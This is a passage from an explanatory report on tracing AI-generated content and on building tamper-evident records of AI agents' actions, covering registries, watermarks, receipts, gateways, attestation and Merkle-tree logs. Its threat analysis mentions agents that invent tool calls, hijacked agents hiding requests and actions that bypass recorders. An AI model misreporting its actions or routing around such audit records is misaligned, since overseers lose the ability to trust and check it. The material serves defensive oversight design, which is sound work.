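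Watermarking needs less storage than a fingerprint registry, as Singhi and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires only one stored value for each creator instead of one for each image. But a registry leaves the output unaltered and can work on shorter text. Krishna and colleagues found that retrieval improved rapidly as text length increased to about 50 tokens, then levelled off. The European Union's marking code treats 200 tokens as the shortest text that current watermarks can mark with even basic reliability.

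The techniques can also work together. C2PA's specification allows for a "soft binding", a fingerprint or watermark that connects an image to its label even after the two are separated. If a social network strips the label from a photograph, the newspaper can compute the photograph's fingerprint, search for it in a store of labels and recover the original label. The signature still shows who issued the label, but the label's connection to this photograph now depends on an approximate match, which has some rate of error. Recovery also works only if someone kept a copy of the label in such a store, which in practice is an output registry.

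OpenAI used all of these techniques for Sora, its video generator. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes visible and invisible marks, C2PA metadata, and image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. OpenAI called the search tools highly accurate. They were an internal output registry, so a newspaper would have had to ask OpenAI to run a search. OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026.

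A missing watermark does not show that a person made something (Southern, 2026, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*), and neither does a failed search. Watermarks are nevertheless becoming common. According to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models worldwide in August 2026 because of a change in European law.

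### The EU's marking code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to make their outputs detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for complying. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

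The code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Registries are optional. The code permits "fingerprinting" (perceptual hashes), which it suggests for images and sound, and "logging" (a searchable, word-for-word record of outputs), which it suggests for text. A company can't rely on either alone. The first draft required them "where necessary", according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields.

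A company that keeps a registry may record only outputs, and the code explicitly creates no general duty to keep prompts. Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the company logs and for how long. The company must delete the records securely once they have served their purpose.

These rules protect privacy but make the registry less useful. If users can switch logging off, those with the most to hide will do so, and the registry will be least complete where it matters most. The ban on recording prompts also makes it harder to tell who wrote a registered text. Suppose a student pastes an essay into a chatbot, asks it to correct the spelling, and gets back nearly the same text. The registry would then contain the student's own essay as a model output. A teacher who searched for it would find a match but, without the prompt, couldn't tell who wrote the essay.

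Signed metadata has privacy problems too, because everyone who receives the file also receives the label. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft acknowledged privacy concerns for watermarks and fingerprints but not for metadata. The final version advises companies to leave sensitive information out of the AI label and to put it in a separate field if it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

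### Gaps in coverage

Anyone who runs a model on private hardware can generate text and images without registering them. Krishna and colleagues replied to this objection in 2023 that most major providers kept their models behind their own services, and that private users can also switch off watermarks. The comparison with watermarks is fair, but it doesn't help a newspaper trace an unregistered output.

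When an image has no match in the registry, Singhi and colleagues propose using a classifier to check it for signs of artificial origin. Their best version averaged 78% accuracy across four commercial image generators, ranging from 98% for DALL-E 3 to 58% for DALL-E 2. Half the test images were real and half were artificial, so guessing would have scored 50%. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that this kind of detection was not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. There is therefore no good substitute for registering the outputs of privately run models.

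Even among commercial services, each registry covers only its own company's outputs. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, notes that fact-checkers must upload an image to each company's checking tool by hand. Checking more registries also raises the chance of a false match. If ten companies each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 10% of genuine photographs will match at least one registry.

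The EU code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common interface that routes each query to the right detector, put a readable signpost in the content that names the detector, join a shared detection service, or use an equally effective method. A signpost would limit the false matches, because the newspaper would query only one company. The requirement doesn't cover the optional registries, although the common interface could probably carry registry queries too.

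Short texts are hard to trace reliably wherever the registry is kept. With a database of 2 million entries, Krishna and colleagues retrieved fewer than 25% of rewritten passages when the query was 20 words long. Some tasks also leave little room for variation, so two people who translate the same sentence may produce identical results. Krishna and colleagues mainly advised using retrieval for longer texts. They also suggested limiting the search to the period when someone could have generated the text, such as the two weeks before an essay was due. Compared with searching a full year, that would remove about 96% of the entries that could match by accident.

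If a model recites a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, the registry will contain it and every later copy will match. For such cases, Krishna and colleagues propose that the company also search the model's training data, since a text that appears in both the registry and the training data is probably a quotation. This would not help the student whose essay the chatbot corrected, because that essay was not in the training data.

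### Attacks and prying

An attacker can also make tiny changes to an AI-generated image so that its fingerprint no longer matches, or alter a genuine photograph so that it does match and people dismiss it as fake. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on NeuralHash, a fingerprint that Apple developed. Singhi and colleagues trained DinoHash to resist such changes. They also argue that encrypting the registry makes false matches impossible to engineer, because the attacker cannot see which fingerprints to imitate. That claim seems too strong, because an attacker who has the fingerprinting software can generate an image with the registered service, compute its fingerprint and use that as the target, which leaves only DinoHash's training to prevent a false match.

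Open access to the search can also reveal what other people generated. An employer could paste in a resignation letter to find out whether a chatbot wrote it, and a stranger could try variations of a private message until one matched. Someone cheating could revise an essay and query repeatedly until the search no longer finds a match. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, admitting only verified users such as teachers, removing personal details from the stored text, and answering only yes or no. But a teacher who receives only "yes" can't compare the texts, which is the best safeguard against chance matches. A trained reviewer at the registry could compare them instead, though that would be slow.

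Encryption can hide the stored material from the people who run the search. In a scheme proposed by Singhi and colleagues, several parties, such as the model's operator and a regulator, each hold part of a decryption key, so no single party can read the registry or the query. The operator encrypts each image's fingerprint before adding it to the registry, and the newspaper's query is encrypted the same way. The servers compare the encrypted fingerprints without decrypting them. The parties must then cooperate to decrypt the result, which shows only whether there was a close match.

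They built a proof of concept and acknowledge that the extra computation could make real-time searches slow. Encryption can't hide the search result, and a yes or no is all the employer with the resignation letter wants, so the registry still has to restrict who may search. A court could also order the holder of an unencrypted archive of full outputs to preserve or disclose it, as a US court did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025.

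An operator may want a search to give a particular answer. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company accused of generating harmful text could search its private database to prove its innocence. But the company could have deleted the text before the search or never recorded it. Tamper-evident storage would expose a later deletion, but it would not reveal text that was never recorded.

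## Choosing who writes the record

Storage can't correct a record that was false or incomplete when written, so a registry's value depends first on who writes its entries.

Suppose the shop in the refund example rents its refunds agent from a software company. The shop is then the owner, the software company is the operator, and the payment service that paid back £84 is the receiver. The agent could write the record of that refund. So could the operator's logging software, a gateway between the agent and the internet, software on protected hardware, the payment service, or an outside recording company. Each can record a different part of the refund, and the shop has to trust somebody different in each case.

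### The agent and its operator

An agent's own account can include the instruction, what it read and how it arrived at the amount. But whatever made the agent misbehave can also corrupt its account. A hijacked agent may leave out the hijacking, and a model can report a tool call it never made.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) deals with invented calls by giving the job of writing the record to the runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The runtime signs a receipt for each call, with the time and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so a call it cites without a valid receipt is suspect. But the operator has the key and could forge any receipt. The shop can't check the receipts independently, because this kind of signature, an HMAC, uses the same secret key for signing and checking. If the operator shared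 the key, the shop could forge receipts too.

The operator's log can cover the most, including the memory note that caused the overpayment. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that packages, signs and timestamps each agent run, then enters it in an append-only log. In tests, the recorder rejected all three kinds of tampering and captured every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. But across ten scenarios it captured only about 65% of the expected evidence streams, because it doesn't yet record some categories of event. None of eleven common tracing tools offered cryptographic protection against tampering, according to their documentation in June 2026.

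These protections apply only after signing. Whoever holds the key can sign a false record, and, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, no later check will detect it. The software company could hide the memory note by leaving it out and signing the rest.

Having someone other than the agent write the record doesn't necessarily solve this. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) argues that an agent can't forge its own audit trail if a "governance platform" signs the entries. But the same platform also issues the agent's identity and runs the log, and outsiders aren't allowed to submit anything. The required entries cover events such as creating, suspending and revoking an agent's identity, so the log could omit the refund. If the software company also ran the platform, the shop would gain little.

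### A gateway between the agent and the outside world

A gateway is a checkpoint that passes an agent's requests to outside services and returns the replies. It records each request actually sent, regardless of how the model's output describes it. If the gateway runs separately from the agent, the agent can't edit the record. But the operator controls the gateway and can alter its software or sign false entries.

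The usual weakness of recording at a gateway is that actions can bypass it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, acknowledges that its recorder misses any action that does. The recorder groups entries into periods called epochs and chains the epochs together. A missing epoch breaks the chain, but nobody can tell from the log alone that an event is missing within an epoch.

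*Agent Authenticator* (2026) makes the gateway harder to bypass by giving it the agent's credentials. A service that requires a signature will reject any call that hasn't passed through the authenticator, which is tied to particular hardware. The authenticator records refused calls as well as allowed ones. It also sends the latest hash of its chain with each call, so every service holds a hash that would expose later changes to the record.

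An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but this leaves a provable gap in its heartbeat, a signed signal it sends at regular intervals. The gap doesn't show what the agent did while the authenticator was off. Editing a local file requires no credential, so the authenticator has to rely on the agent's own software to report such actions, and it labels them as reported by that software.

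Testing whether a gateway has recorded every call requires records from the outside services that receive the calls. *Mandato* (2026) plans to restart its gateway and disrupt its decision service during operation, then measure what share of the calls those services observed also appear in the gateway's log. The target is 100%. There are no results yet, but this is the right test, and other gateways could use it too.

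### Protected hardware

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not what software was using the key. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter and still produce validly signed records.

Hardware attestation is meant to expose such a change. As the software loads, a protected chip stores hashes of it, called measurements, then signs them with a key that the operator can't extract. An outside verifier compares them with the measurements of the approved software. Trusted execution environments also isolate the running software from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, considers them the most powerful of the audit and attestation techniques it covers.

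Sokolov shows how to connect an attestation to a particular action. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs its measurements together with a hash of that number and the action's recorded outcome. In a small test, the verifier accepted a valid attestation, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected an old attestation and a forged outcome. Sokolov ran this on an emulated chip and used a made-up value in place of a real model's measurement. The test therefore supports the protocol's logic but provides little evidence about the security of real hardware.

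*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a much fuller system called Omega, built on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100. Omega runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud company can't read or change, and runs the model on a graphics processor with similar protection. Software outside the agents' control logs every model call, tool call and policy decision. The user receives the relevant part of the log with each result.

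Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Omega can reuse most of this work, and attesting one task's input and output added about 200 milliseconds. Checking a tool call against the user's policy took 39.8 milliseconds. Each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers without hardware protection. The measurements mainly cover speed and blocked attacks, so they don't show how complete the log would be in practice.

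Bodea and colleagues also ran these tests without the hardware layer that is supposed to isolate the logging software from the agents, because the prototype didn't have it yet. They estimate that adding it would slow the system by at most 0.03%. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). This is a considerable gap because Omega is designed to withstand a dishonest cloud company, which has physical access to its own machines.

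The shop would have to trust the chip maker, the verifier and whoever approved the logging software, instead of trusting the operator to leave that software alone. The operator could still run a second, unprotected agent and keep its actions out of the attested log. Receivers could prevent this by refusing requests from unattested agents, but the arrangement would then depend on receivers as well.

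### Receipts signed by the receiver

The payment service can record what request arrived and what it did in response, but not what the customer asked for or what was in the agent's memory. It is still a better source than the operator on whether £84 left the account, and it is usually a separate company.

Figuera builds a protocol called Sello on this. Before the task starts, whoever issues the agent's access token includes the owner's public encryption key in it, and perhaps a list of logs to use. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the signature. When the refund request arrives, the payment service does the following:

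1. It checks the token and reads the shop's encryption key from it.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the shop's key and signs the result with its own key.
5. It publishes the signed receipt to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

In outline, with $H$ as a hash function, the published receipt is

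$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{service}}\big(H(\text{token}),\ \mathrm{Encrypt}_{\text{owner}}(\text{details})\big)$$

The hash of the token stays readable so that the owner can find the receipt. To reconstruct what the agent did, the shop follows these steps:

1. It hashes its copy of the token and searches each log for that value.
2. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it, and checks the inclusion proof.
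3. It looks up the payment service's public key in a registry of services and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the details with its private key.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the payment service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. The log's operator can't read the details, but anyone can see which service signed. Figuera suggests that a later version could also encrypt each receipt to a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's help.

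Unless the payment service adds the amount in an optional field, the £84 appears in the receipt only inside a hash, and the shop needs a copy of the original request to confirm it. The agent identifier comes from the token, so two running copies of the agent that share a token look the same. The shop also has to know about every token, because if the operator obtained another one without telling the shop, the shop would not know what to search for.

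The registry of services must also be trusted, because whoever signs it could list a false key under the payment service's name. Figuera describes the current registry, a signed file, as a stopgap.

Sello handles stolen keys more carefully. A thief with the payment service's key can put any timestamp on a forged receipt, but can't change when the log accepted it. The shop therefore ignores the receipt's timestamp and rejects any receipt that the log accepted after the service revoked the key. Forgeries that the log accepted before the revocation still pass.

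The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. Figuera measured it on an Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log running in the same process. Each signed envelope was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action. In runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would therefore use nearly half of one processor core to create receipts. Verifying receipts in a batch took slightly longer, about 0.32 milliseconds each, so an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds.

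The benchmark leaves out the network and any real public log. Figuera proposes that services publish receipts in the background so that agents don't have to wait. This seems sensible, but a service that crashed after replying could lose the receipt.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and credits only Sello with receiver-side signing. That seems unfair to Signet, one of the seven, because Figuera also says that an MCP server using Signet signs its responses with its own key. Signet lacks other parts of Sello, including the public log, but receiver signatures are less unusual than the comparison suggests.

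### A log that the receiver keeps

A receiver can also keep its own signed log without publishing anything. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design in which each organisation checks requests from other organisations' agents and records the actions it allows. Each entry lists the requesting agent, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments.

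In a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models, turning on all of ATI's blocking checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Some of the values behind those averages are inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks run in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. These figures measure blocking, and the log doesn't contribute to that. The full set of checks took about 174 microseconds per request, including about 24 to add a log entry. Adding a log entry is much faster than creating a Sello receipt, but it doesn't involve encrypting the entry to an owner or publishing it.

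In a separate, short test of the log, the checks detected every change to an existing entry and every forged signature. They didn't detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also construct a different history that passes every check. All the organisations in the simulation ran in one process and shared one log, so they weren't really independent of each other.

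A payment service with such a log could contradict a false account from the software company. But if the payment service had doubled the refund by mistake, it could rewrite the entry before showing it to the shop. Under Sello, it could still sign a false receipt, but it could not quietly change the receipt after publishing it.

ATI also lets the receiver ask which model, tools and system prompt the calling agent is using. The caller's own computer produces the answer, so ATI can't detect a false answer if that computer is compromised. Hardware attestation could address this, but Nguyen and Husain haven't built it.

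### An independent recorder

An outside company could record agents' actions across many services and have no stake in any particular refund. In 2026, Li specified a protocol for this, AEGIS, which links events in a hash chain and signs them. Li also reviewed 25 existing systems and found that none met all six core requirements. A check on 42 of the ratings found fairly weak agreement between raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, 93% of the ratings were within one step of each other. The individual scores are not very reliable, but the finding may well be right.

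Li's software comes with 202 tests, which cover areas such as protocol conformance, consistent data formats and tamper detection. Passing them shows that the recorder correctly handles the events it receives. The tests don't show whether it receives every event, which depends on where it gets its information.

Under OpenExecution, a specification that implements AEGIS, an independent recorder mostly compiles what other parties report. A platform such as GitHub, which hosts software code, can notify the recorder when an agent changes something. A gateway can pass on the calls it intercepts. The agent can also report its own actions, which OpenExecution treats as the weakest evidence. In the specification's published list, only the connections to GitHub and to OpenClaw, an agent gateway, were working, and six others were planned.

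OpenExecution ranks a gateway's observation above a platform's notification, and even above an event that both the platform and the agent have reported. This order is questionable because, if the operator runs the gateway, GitHub's account of what changed on GitHub is probably better evidence than the gateway's.

GitHub's notifications also use an HMAC, so GitHub and the recorder share the secret key. The recorder can be confident that a notification came from GitHub, but can't prove this to a court, because it could have produced the same signature itself. Signatures made with a private key, as in Sello, don't have this problem.

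Independence also depends on who controls the recorder's signing key. OpenExecution describes the platform in one passage as the only holder of the private key, but elsewhere describes customer-controlled keys. If the customer is the operator, the second arrangement gives the operator back the power to sign false records.

### Actions that leave no receipt

If an agent never calls a participating receiver, there are no receipts, and the owner can't use them to tell whether it did nothing or spent an hour deleting local files. An attacker who wants to steal data will send it to a server that issues no receipts, so receiver-side records are likely to be missing for some of the worst actions.

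Even if most services issue receipts, an agent that calls many services is likely to be missing some. If 90% of services issued receipts and an agent called 20 services chosen at random, the chance of a complete set would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

Figuera suggests that a few designated services could send regular heartbeat receipts during each session. If the heartbeats stopped, the owner would have evidence that someone was suppressing records. The operator might be able to block the heartbeats too, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner. Figuera hasn't built any of this, and heartbeats can't reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

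A receiver can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened, and that receipt alone would not reveal the lie. The owner's best defence is to look for receipts from other services that the action should have involved. For example, if the payment service and the software company invented a refund, the shop's bank would have no matching record. This check fails when an action involves only one receiver or when all the receivers are colluding.

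A dishonest receiver can also sign an old event again so that one refund looks like two. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signing key, token, action, hashes and time to the nearest second. But the receiver writes the time, so it could enter a later time. The rule can also merge two genuine, identical payments made within the same second.

### Getting back every matching entry

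Even when every receipt has reached the log, the owner may not get them all back. An inclusion proof shows that a returned entry is in the log, but not whether the log left out other entries. If the shop's agent has 20 receipts in the log and the log returns only 10, all 10 will pass every check.

An owner can miss receipts even when no one is dishonest. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index every field in a receipt, so a search by token hash may not work without extra software. The owner may also search one log when some of the receipts are in another. The current version of Sello helps owners find receipts but doesn't prove they have found them all. Figuera sets out three remedies.

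With **signed exhaustive answers**, the log's operator signs a statement that the answer contains every match up to a given point. This takes the owner little effort, but the operator can still sign a false statement. If the missing receipt turns up elsewhere, perhaps in the payment service's files, the shop can use it with the signed statement to prove that the answer was false.

The owner can scan the whole log by downloading every entry and searching them privately, so the log's operator can't filter the results. The amount of data to download depends on how much everyone else publishes. If services published a billion receipts a day, the envelopes alone would total 467 gigabytes daily. A large bank could handle this, but a small shop would probably have to pay someone else to do the scanning and then trust them.

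**Several logs.** Each service submits its receipts to several independent logs, and the owner searches all of them. If three logs each accidentally omitted 1% of matching receipts, and their errors were independent, about one matching receipt in a million would be missing from all three. Deliberately hiding a receipt would require all three operators to cooperate.

Using several logs looks like the most practical of these remedies for ordinary owners, and an auditor with a serious case could also scan the logs in full. None of the three can recover a receipt that the receiver never submitted.

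### Why a receiver would take part

Receivers do the extra work in Sello, while owners get most of the benefit. A receipt can also become evidence against the receiver that signed it. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no service had adopted Sello and that services had no reason to, since no law, commercial pressure or customer demand required it.

Figuera considers three possible incentives. A regulator could require receipts, and Figuera points to the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. But those duties apply to the companies that build and deploy high-risk AI systems, so a new rule would be needed to cover a bank or retailer that only receives an agent's request. Payment systems could refuse to settle a transaction unless the service issues a receipt. If enough customers learned to value receipts, services that issue them might also be able to charge more.

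Payment seems the most promising of these, because receivers already lose money in disputes. Shopify's move to give merchants more evidence about agents' orders suggests that some merchants want better records. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a similar opportunity in publishing, where publishers check an agent's licence token before serving content and an append-only ledger records the licensing transaction. Publishers that want payment for their articles have their own reason to check the token. Commercial incentives like these would probably produce good records of purchases and licences long before they produced any record of an agent sending a threatening email.

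### Matching the writer to the threat

The shop should have at least two records of its refund. Only the operator's log is likely to contain the memory note, and the payment service's receipt is the best evidence of what it paid. Figuera suggests comparing receipts with the agent's own log and treating any disagreement as a warning. The comparison is most useful when the two writers have opposing interests, as an operator and a receiver often do in a dispute about money. It requires a shared task reference or some other way to match the entries. According to *AI Identity*, no standard for exchanging logs between organisations had been widely adopted by April 2026.

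| Threat | Most suitable writer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a tool call | The operator's runtime, with a key the model can't reach | The operator forges the record |
| A hijacked agent hides its requests | A separate gateway that holds the agent's credentials | The agent acts locally or uses a service that needs no credentials |
| The operator rewrites old entries | A gateway that gives each receiver its latest hash | The entries were false from the start, or nobody compares the hashes |
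| The operator omits or invents outside actions | The receivers, through signed and published receipts | Some receivers don't take part, or they collude |
| The operator secretly changes the model or logging software | Attested software on protected hardware | The operator runs another agent elsewhere, or someone breaks the hardware |
| The receiver misstates what it did | The operator's gateway, checked against the receiver's receipt | The receiver gave the gateway a false reply |
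| The operator and one receiver collude | Other receivers involved in the action, or an independent recorder with its own sources | No other party saw the action |
| The agent damages files on its own machine | Attested software on that machine, outside the agent's control | The software doesn't record that type of action |

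## Making the log tamper-evident and getting it checked

The payment service's receipt for the £84 refund will help the shop only if nobody can change or remove it unnoticed. Hashes make such changes detectable, but only to someone with an earlier hash to compare. The mathematics is settled, and web browsers have relied on it for more than a decade, but getting somebody to compare the hashes has been harder.

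### Resealing a hash chain

halo-record, the open-source audit trail that Zorz described, is a good example of the problem. A vendor runs it inside an AI agent. Each tool call, model call, data access or approval becomes one line in a hash-chained file, which anyone can recheck without a key or the vendor's permission. A demonstration invites people to delete a line and reload the report, which then flags the break.

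A hash chain alone catches only a careless vendor, because a determined one can delete a day's unfavorable records and recompute the later hashes. The developer, Brian Kuan, announced the software on Hacker News in July 2026, in a *Show HN* post under the username brian_kuan. He acknowledged that the chain can't reveal omissions but maintained that it proves nobody edited anything. A reader asked why a vendor that holds the whole chain couldn't also edit or reorder records and then recompute the hashes. A vendor could do this, and Kuan agreed in the discussion that the protection comes from publishing the hashes on a schedule.

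The remedy is for a witness outside the vendor's control to store the chain's record count and latest hash regularly, perhaps every midnight. A resealed chain will not match these stored values, and the witness never needs to see the records.

The vendor can still alter anything it wrote since the last midnight, so shorter intervals are safer. It can also leave an action out from the start. The only omissions that a count and a hash can expose are removals of records the witness has already counted, although Kuan's announcement presents the witness as a remedy for omissions in general. As brian_kuan pointed out, the customer will notice if the vendor stops sending the count and hash.

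Anyone can run a witness, but it is useful only to people who trust it, so a vendor that runs its own proves nothing to its customers. One reader of the announcement noted that no well-known organization was hosting one, and Kuan hopes to sell that service. In the meantime, the customer can be the witness, since this only requires storing two numbers a day. The vendor should sign each pair of numbers, because otherwise it could later claim the customer made them up.

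### Eight receipts in a Merkle tree

A hash chain is also slow to check. To confirm that one early record is still in a chain of a million, the shop would have to download every later record, most of them other people's, and recompute every hash. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root.

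The standard formulas come from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the specification for public logs of website certificates. Each entry $d_i$ gets a leaf hash, and each pair of neighbouring hashes $a$ and $b$ gets a node hash above it:

$$\text{leaf}(d_i) = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d_i) \qquad\qquad \text{node}(a, b) = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-256. The extra byte at the front, 0 for a leaf and 1 for a node, stops anyone from passing off two joined hashes as an entry.

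Suppose a log holds eight receipts, numbered 0 to 7, and the refund is entry 3. The tree looks like this, with `h23` as the node above `h2` and `h3`, and so on:

```
                      root
               /                \
          h0123                  h4567
         /     \                /     \
      h01       h23          h45       h67
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
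```

The log's operator signs the root, together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as a signed tree head. The signature lets readers detect whether the root was changed in transit. It also prevents the operator from later denying that it published that root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

To prove that the refund is in the log, the operator sends the shop three hashes: $h_2$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{4567}$. The shop already has the receipt, so it can do the rest:

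1. It hashes the receipt to get $h_3 = \text{leaf}(d_3)$.
2. It combines this with the first hash it received: $h_{23} = \text{node}(h_2, h_3)$.
3. It combines the result with the second: $h_{0123} = \text{node}(h_{01}, h_{23})$.
4. It combines that with the third, $\text{node}(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$, and compares the answer with the signed root.

If the two match, the receipt is in the log. Faking a match would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The shop learns nothing readable about the other seven receipts.

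A consistency proof answers a different question, whether the operator has changed anything since the shop last looked. Suppose the shop saved the root when the log had only four entries. That old root was $h_{0123}$. Now the log has eight entries, and the operator sends one hash, $h_{4567}$. The shop checks that

$$\text{node}(\text{saved root},\ h_{4567}) = \text{new root}$$

If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four receipts, it could not find a value for $h_{4567}$ that makes this true. The proof is short because four entries fill half of the tree. If the shop had saved the root at three entries, it would need four hashes: $h_{01}$ and $h_2$ to rebuild the old root, then $h_3$ and $h_{4567}$ to build the new one from the same pieces.

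An inclusion proof for a log of $n$ entries contains about $\log_2 n$ hashes, so doubling the log adds one hash. Since $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion, a proof for a log of a billion entries contains about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a hash chain of that length, the shop would have to download half a billion records on average.

A log needs efficient consistency proofs even if its inclusion proofs are small. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (2019) gives the example of CONIKS, a directory of encryption keys. CONIKS could not efficiently prove that nobody had removed an entry, so each user had to check their own key in every new version. For a messaging service with a billion users and 10,000 key changes a day, each creating a new version, sending the 960-byte proofs would take 111 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

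None of this requires the operator to be honest. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* had already described a similar tree for an untrusted logger. The design assumes there are auditors who will challenge the logger to prove that old entries are still there.

### Two versions of the same log

An operator can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two trees. Suppose it is colluding with the payment service. It shows the shop a log that contains the £84 receipt, and shows a regulator a log with something else in that place. Both versions have eight entries and a valid signature, and each will pass its own consistency proofs as long as the operator keeps adding to both. Engineers call this a split view, and neither the shop nor the regulator can detect it alone.

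Users who have been shown different versions of the log can detect this by comparing their signed tree heads. If the sizes match and the roots don't, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anyone can verify that. If the sizes differ, the users can ask for a consistency proof between the two tree heads, which the operator won't be able to produce.

Laurie and colleagues proposed that everyone who uses a log should exchange tree heads in this way, which they called gossip, and left the details to a later document. That is a lot to expect of a small shop. Witnesses concentrate the job in a few independent organisations. Each time the log grows, a witness does the following:

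1. It receives the new signed tree head, along with a consistency proof from the last one it accepted.
2. It checks the proof and refuses to continue if the proof fails.
3. It adds its own signature to the new tree head and remembers the new size and root.

The shop then accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. How many is enough depends on how many might be dishonest. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, the shop and the regulator each require $k$ signatures, and $f$ witnesses are willing to sign anything. An honest witness will sign only one version of the log, while a dishonest one will sign both. Two versions need $2k$ signatures, and the witnesses can supply at most $(n - f) + 2f = n + f$. A split view is therefore possible only if

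$$f \ge 2k - n$$

With five witnesses and a threshold of three signatures, a log operator can get two conflicting versions of the log accepted if a single dishonest witness signs both. Raising the threshold to four means that three witnesses would have to sign both, but then the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

A witness doesn't read the entries, so it would sign a log full of false receipts. A monitor downloads and reads every entry, rebuilds the tree, compares the root with the signed one and looks for entries that should not be there.

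Split views matter most when an attacker wants to deceive one particular person. transparency.dev points out that a compromised key server could give false public keys to chosen victims with little chance of being noticed. Sello, the receipt protocol from the previous section, is vulnerable to this because the shop looks up the payment service's key in a central registry of services. Putting that registry in a witnessed log would force whoever runs it to show everyone the same keys.

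### Anchoring to a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single party can easily rewrite it. An operator can publish its latest hash there instead of sending it to a witness, much as Surety publishes its hashes in the *New York Times*.

*Agent Flight Recorder* describes how to do this for an agent's actions. The recorder builds a Merkle tree over each epoch, for example every 100 events, and combines its root $M_t$ with the result for the previous epoch:

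$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

Only this 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous one go onto the blockchain. The operator keeps the records and may encrypt them.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event, which has no later hash to check it against. Adding Merkle trees raised this to 100%. In these tests, however, the attacker left the other hashes unchanged. The researchers also created a second, internally valid history from some point onwards, as a vendor does when it reseals a chain. Neither method ever detected this, but with anchoring the verifier detected it every time.

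That result supports outside copies in general more than it supports blockchains. Changing the history changes its hash, so a witness with the old hash would also have detected the second version. The researchers did not test a witness, a timestamping service or any other alternative.

Recording an event took little time or storage, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The price of anchoring depends on the blockchain. The researchers measured on a test network how much computation each anchor needs, then projected the fees. For 100,000 events in epochs of 100, the projected fees were $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain and $2.30 on a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches.

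Shorter epochs cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one event per second, epochs of 10 events leave a 10-second window and cost $22.95 in total for the same 100,000 events on the cheaper network. Epochs of 1,000 events leave about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents in total. These costs assume an Ethereum price of $2,500 and constant fees.

The table follows the comparison in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

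| Method | What the parties have to trust | Cost per event | What remains if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside copy | The operator | None | Nothing |
| Signed summaries for the other party | The operator's signing key | Negligible | Whatever the other party received |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low | The log, if others have copies |
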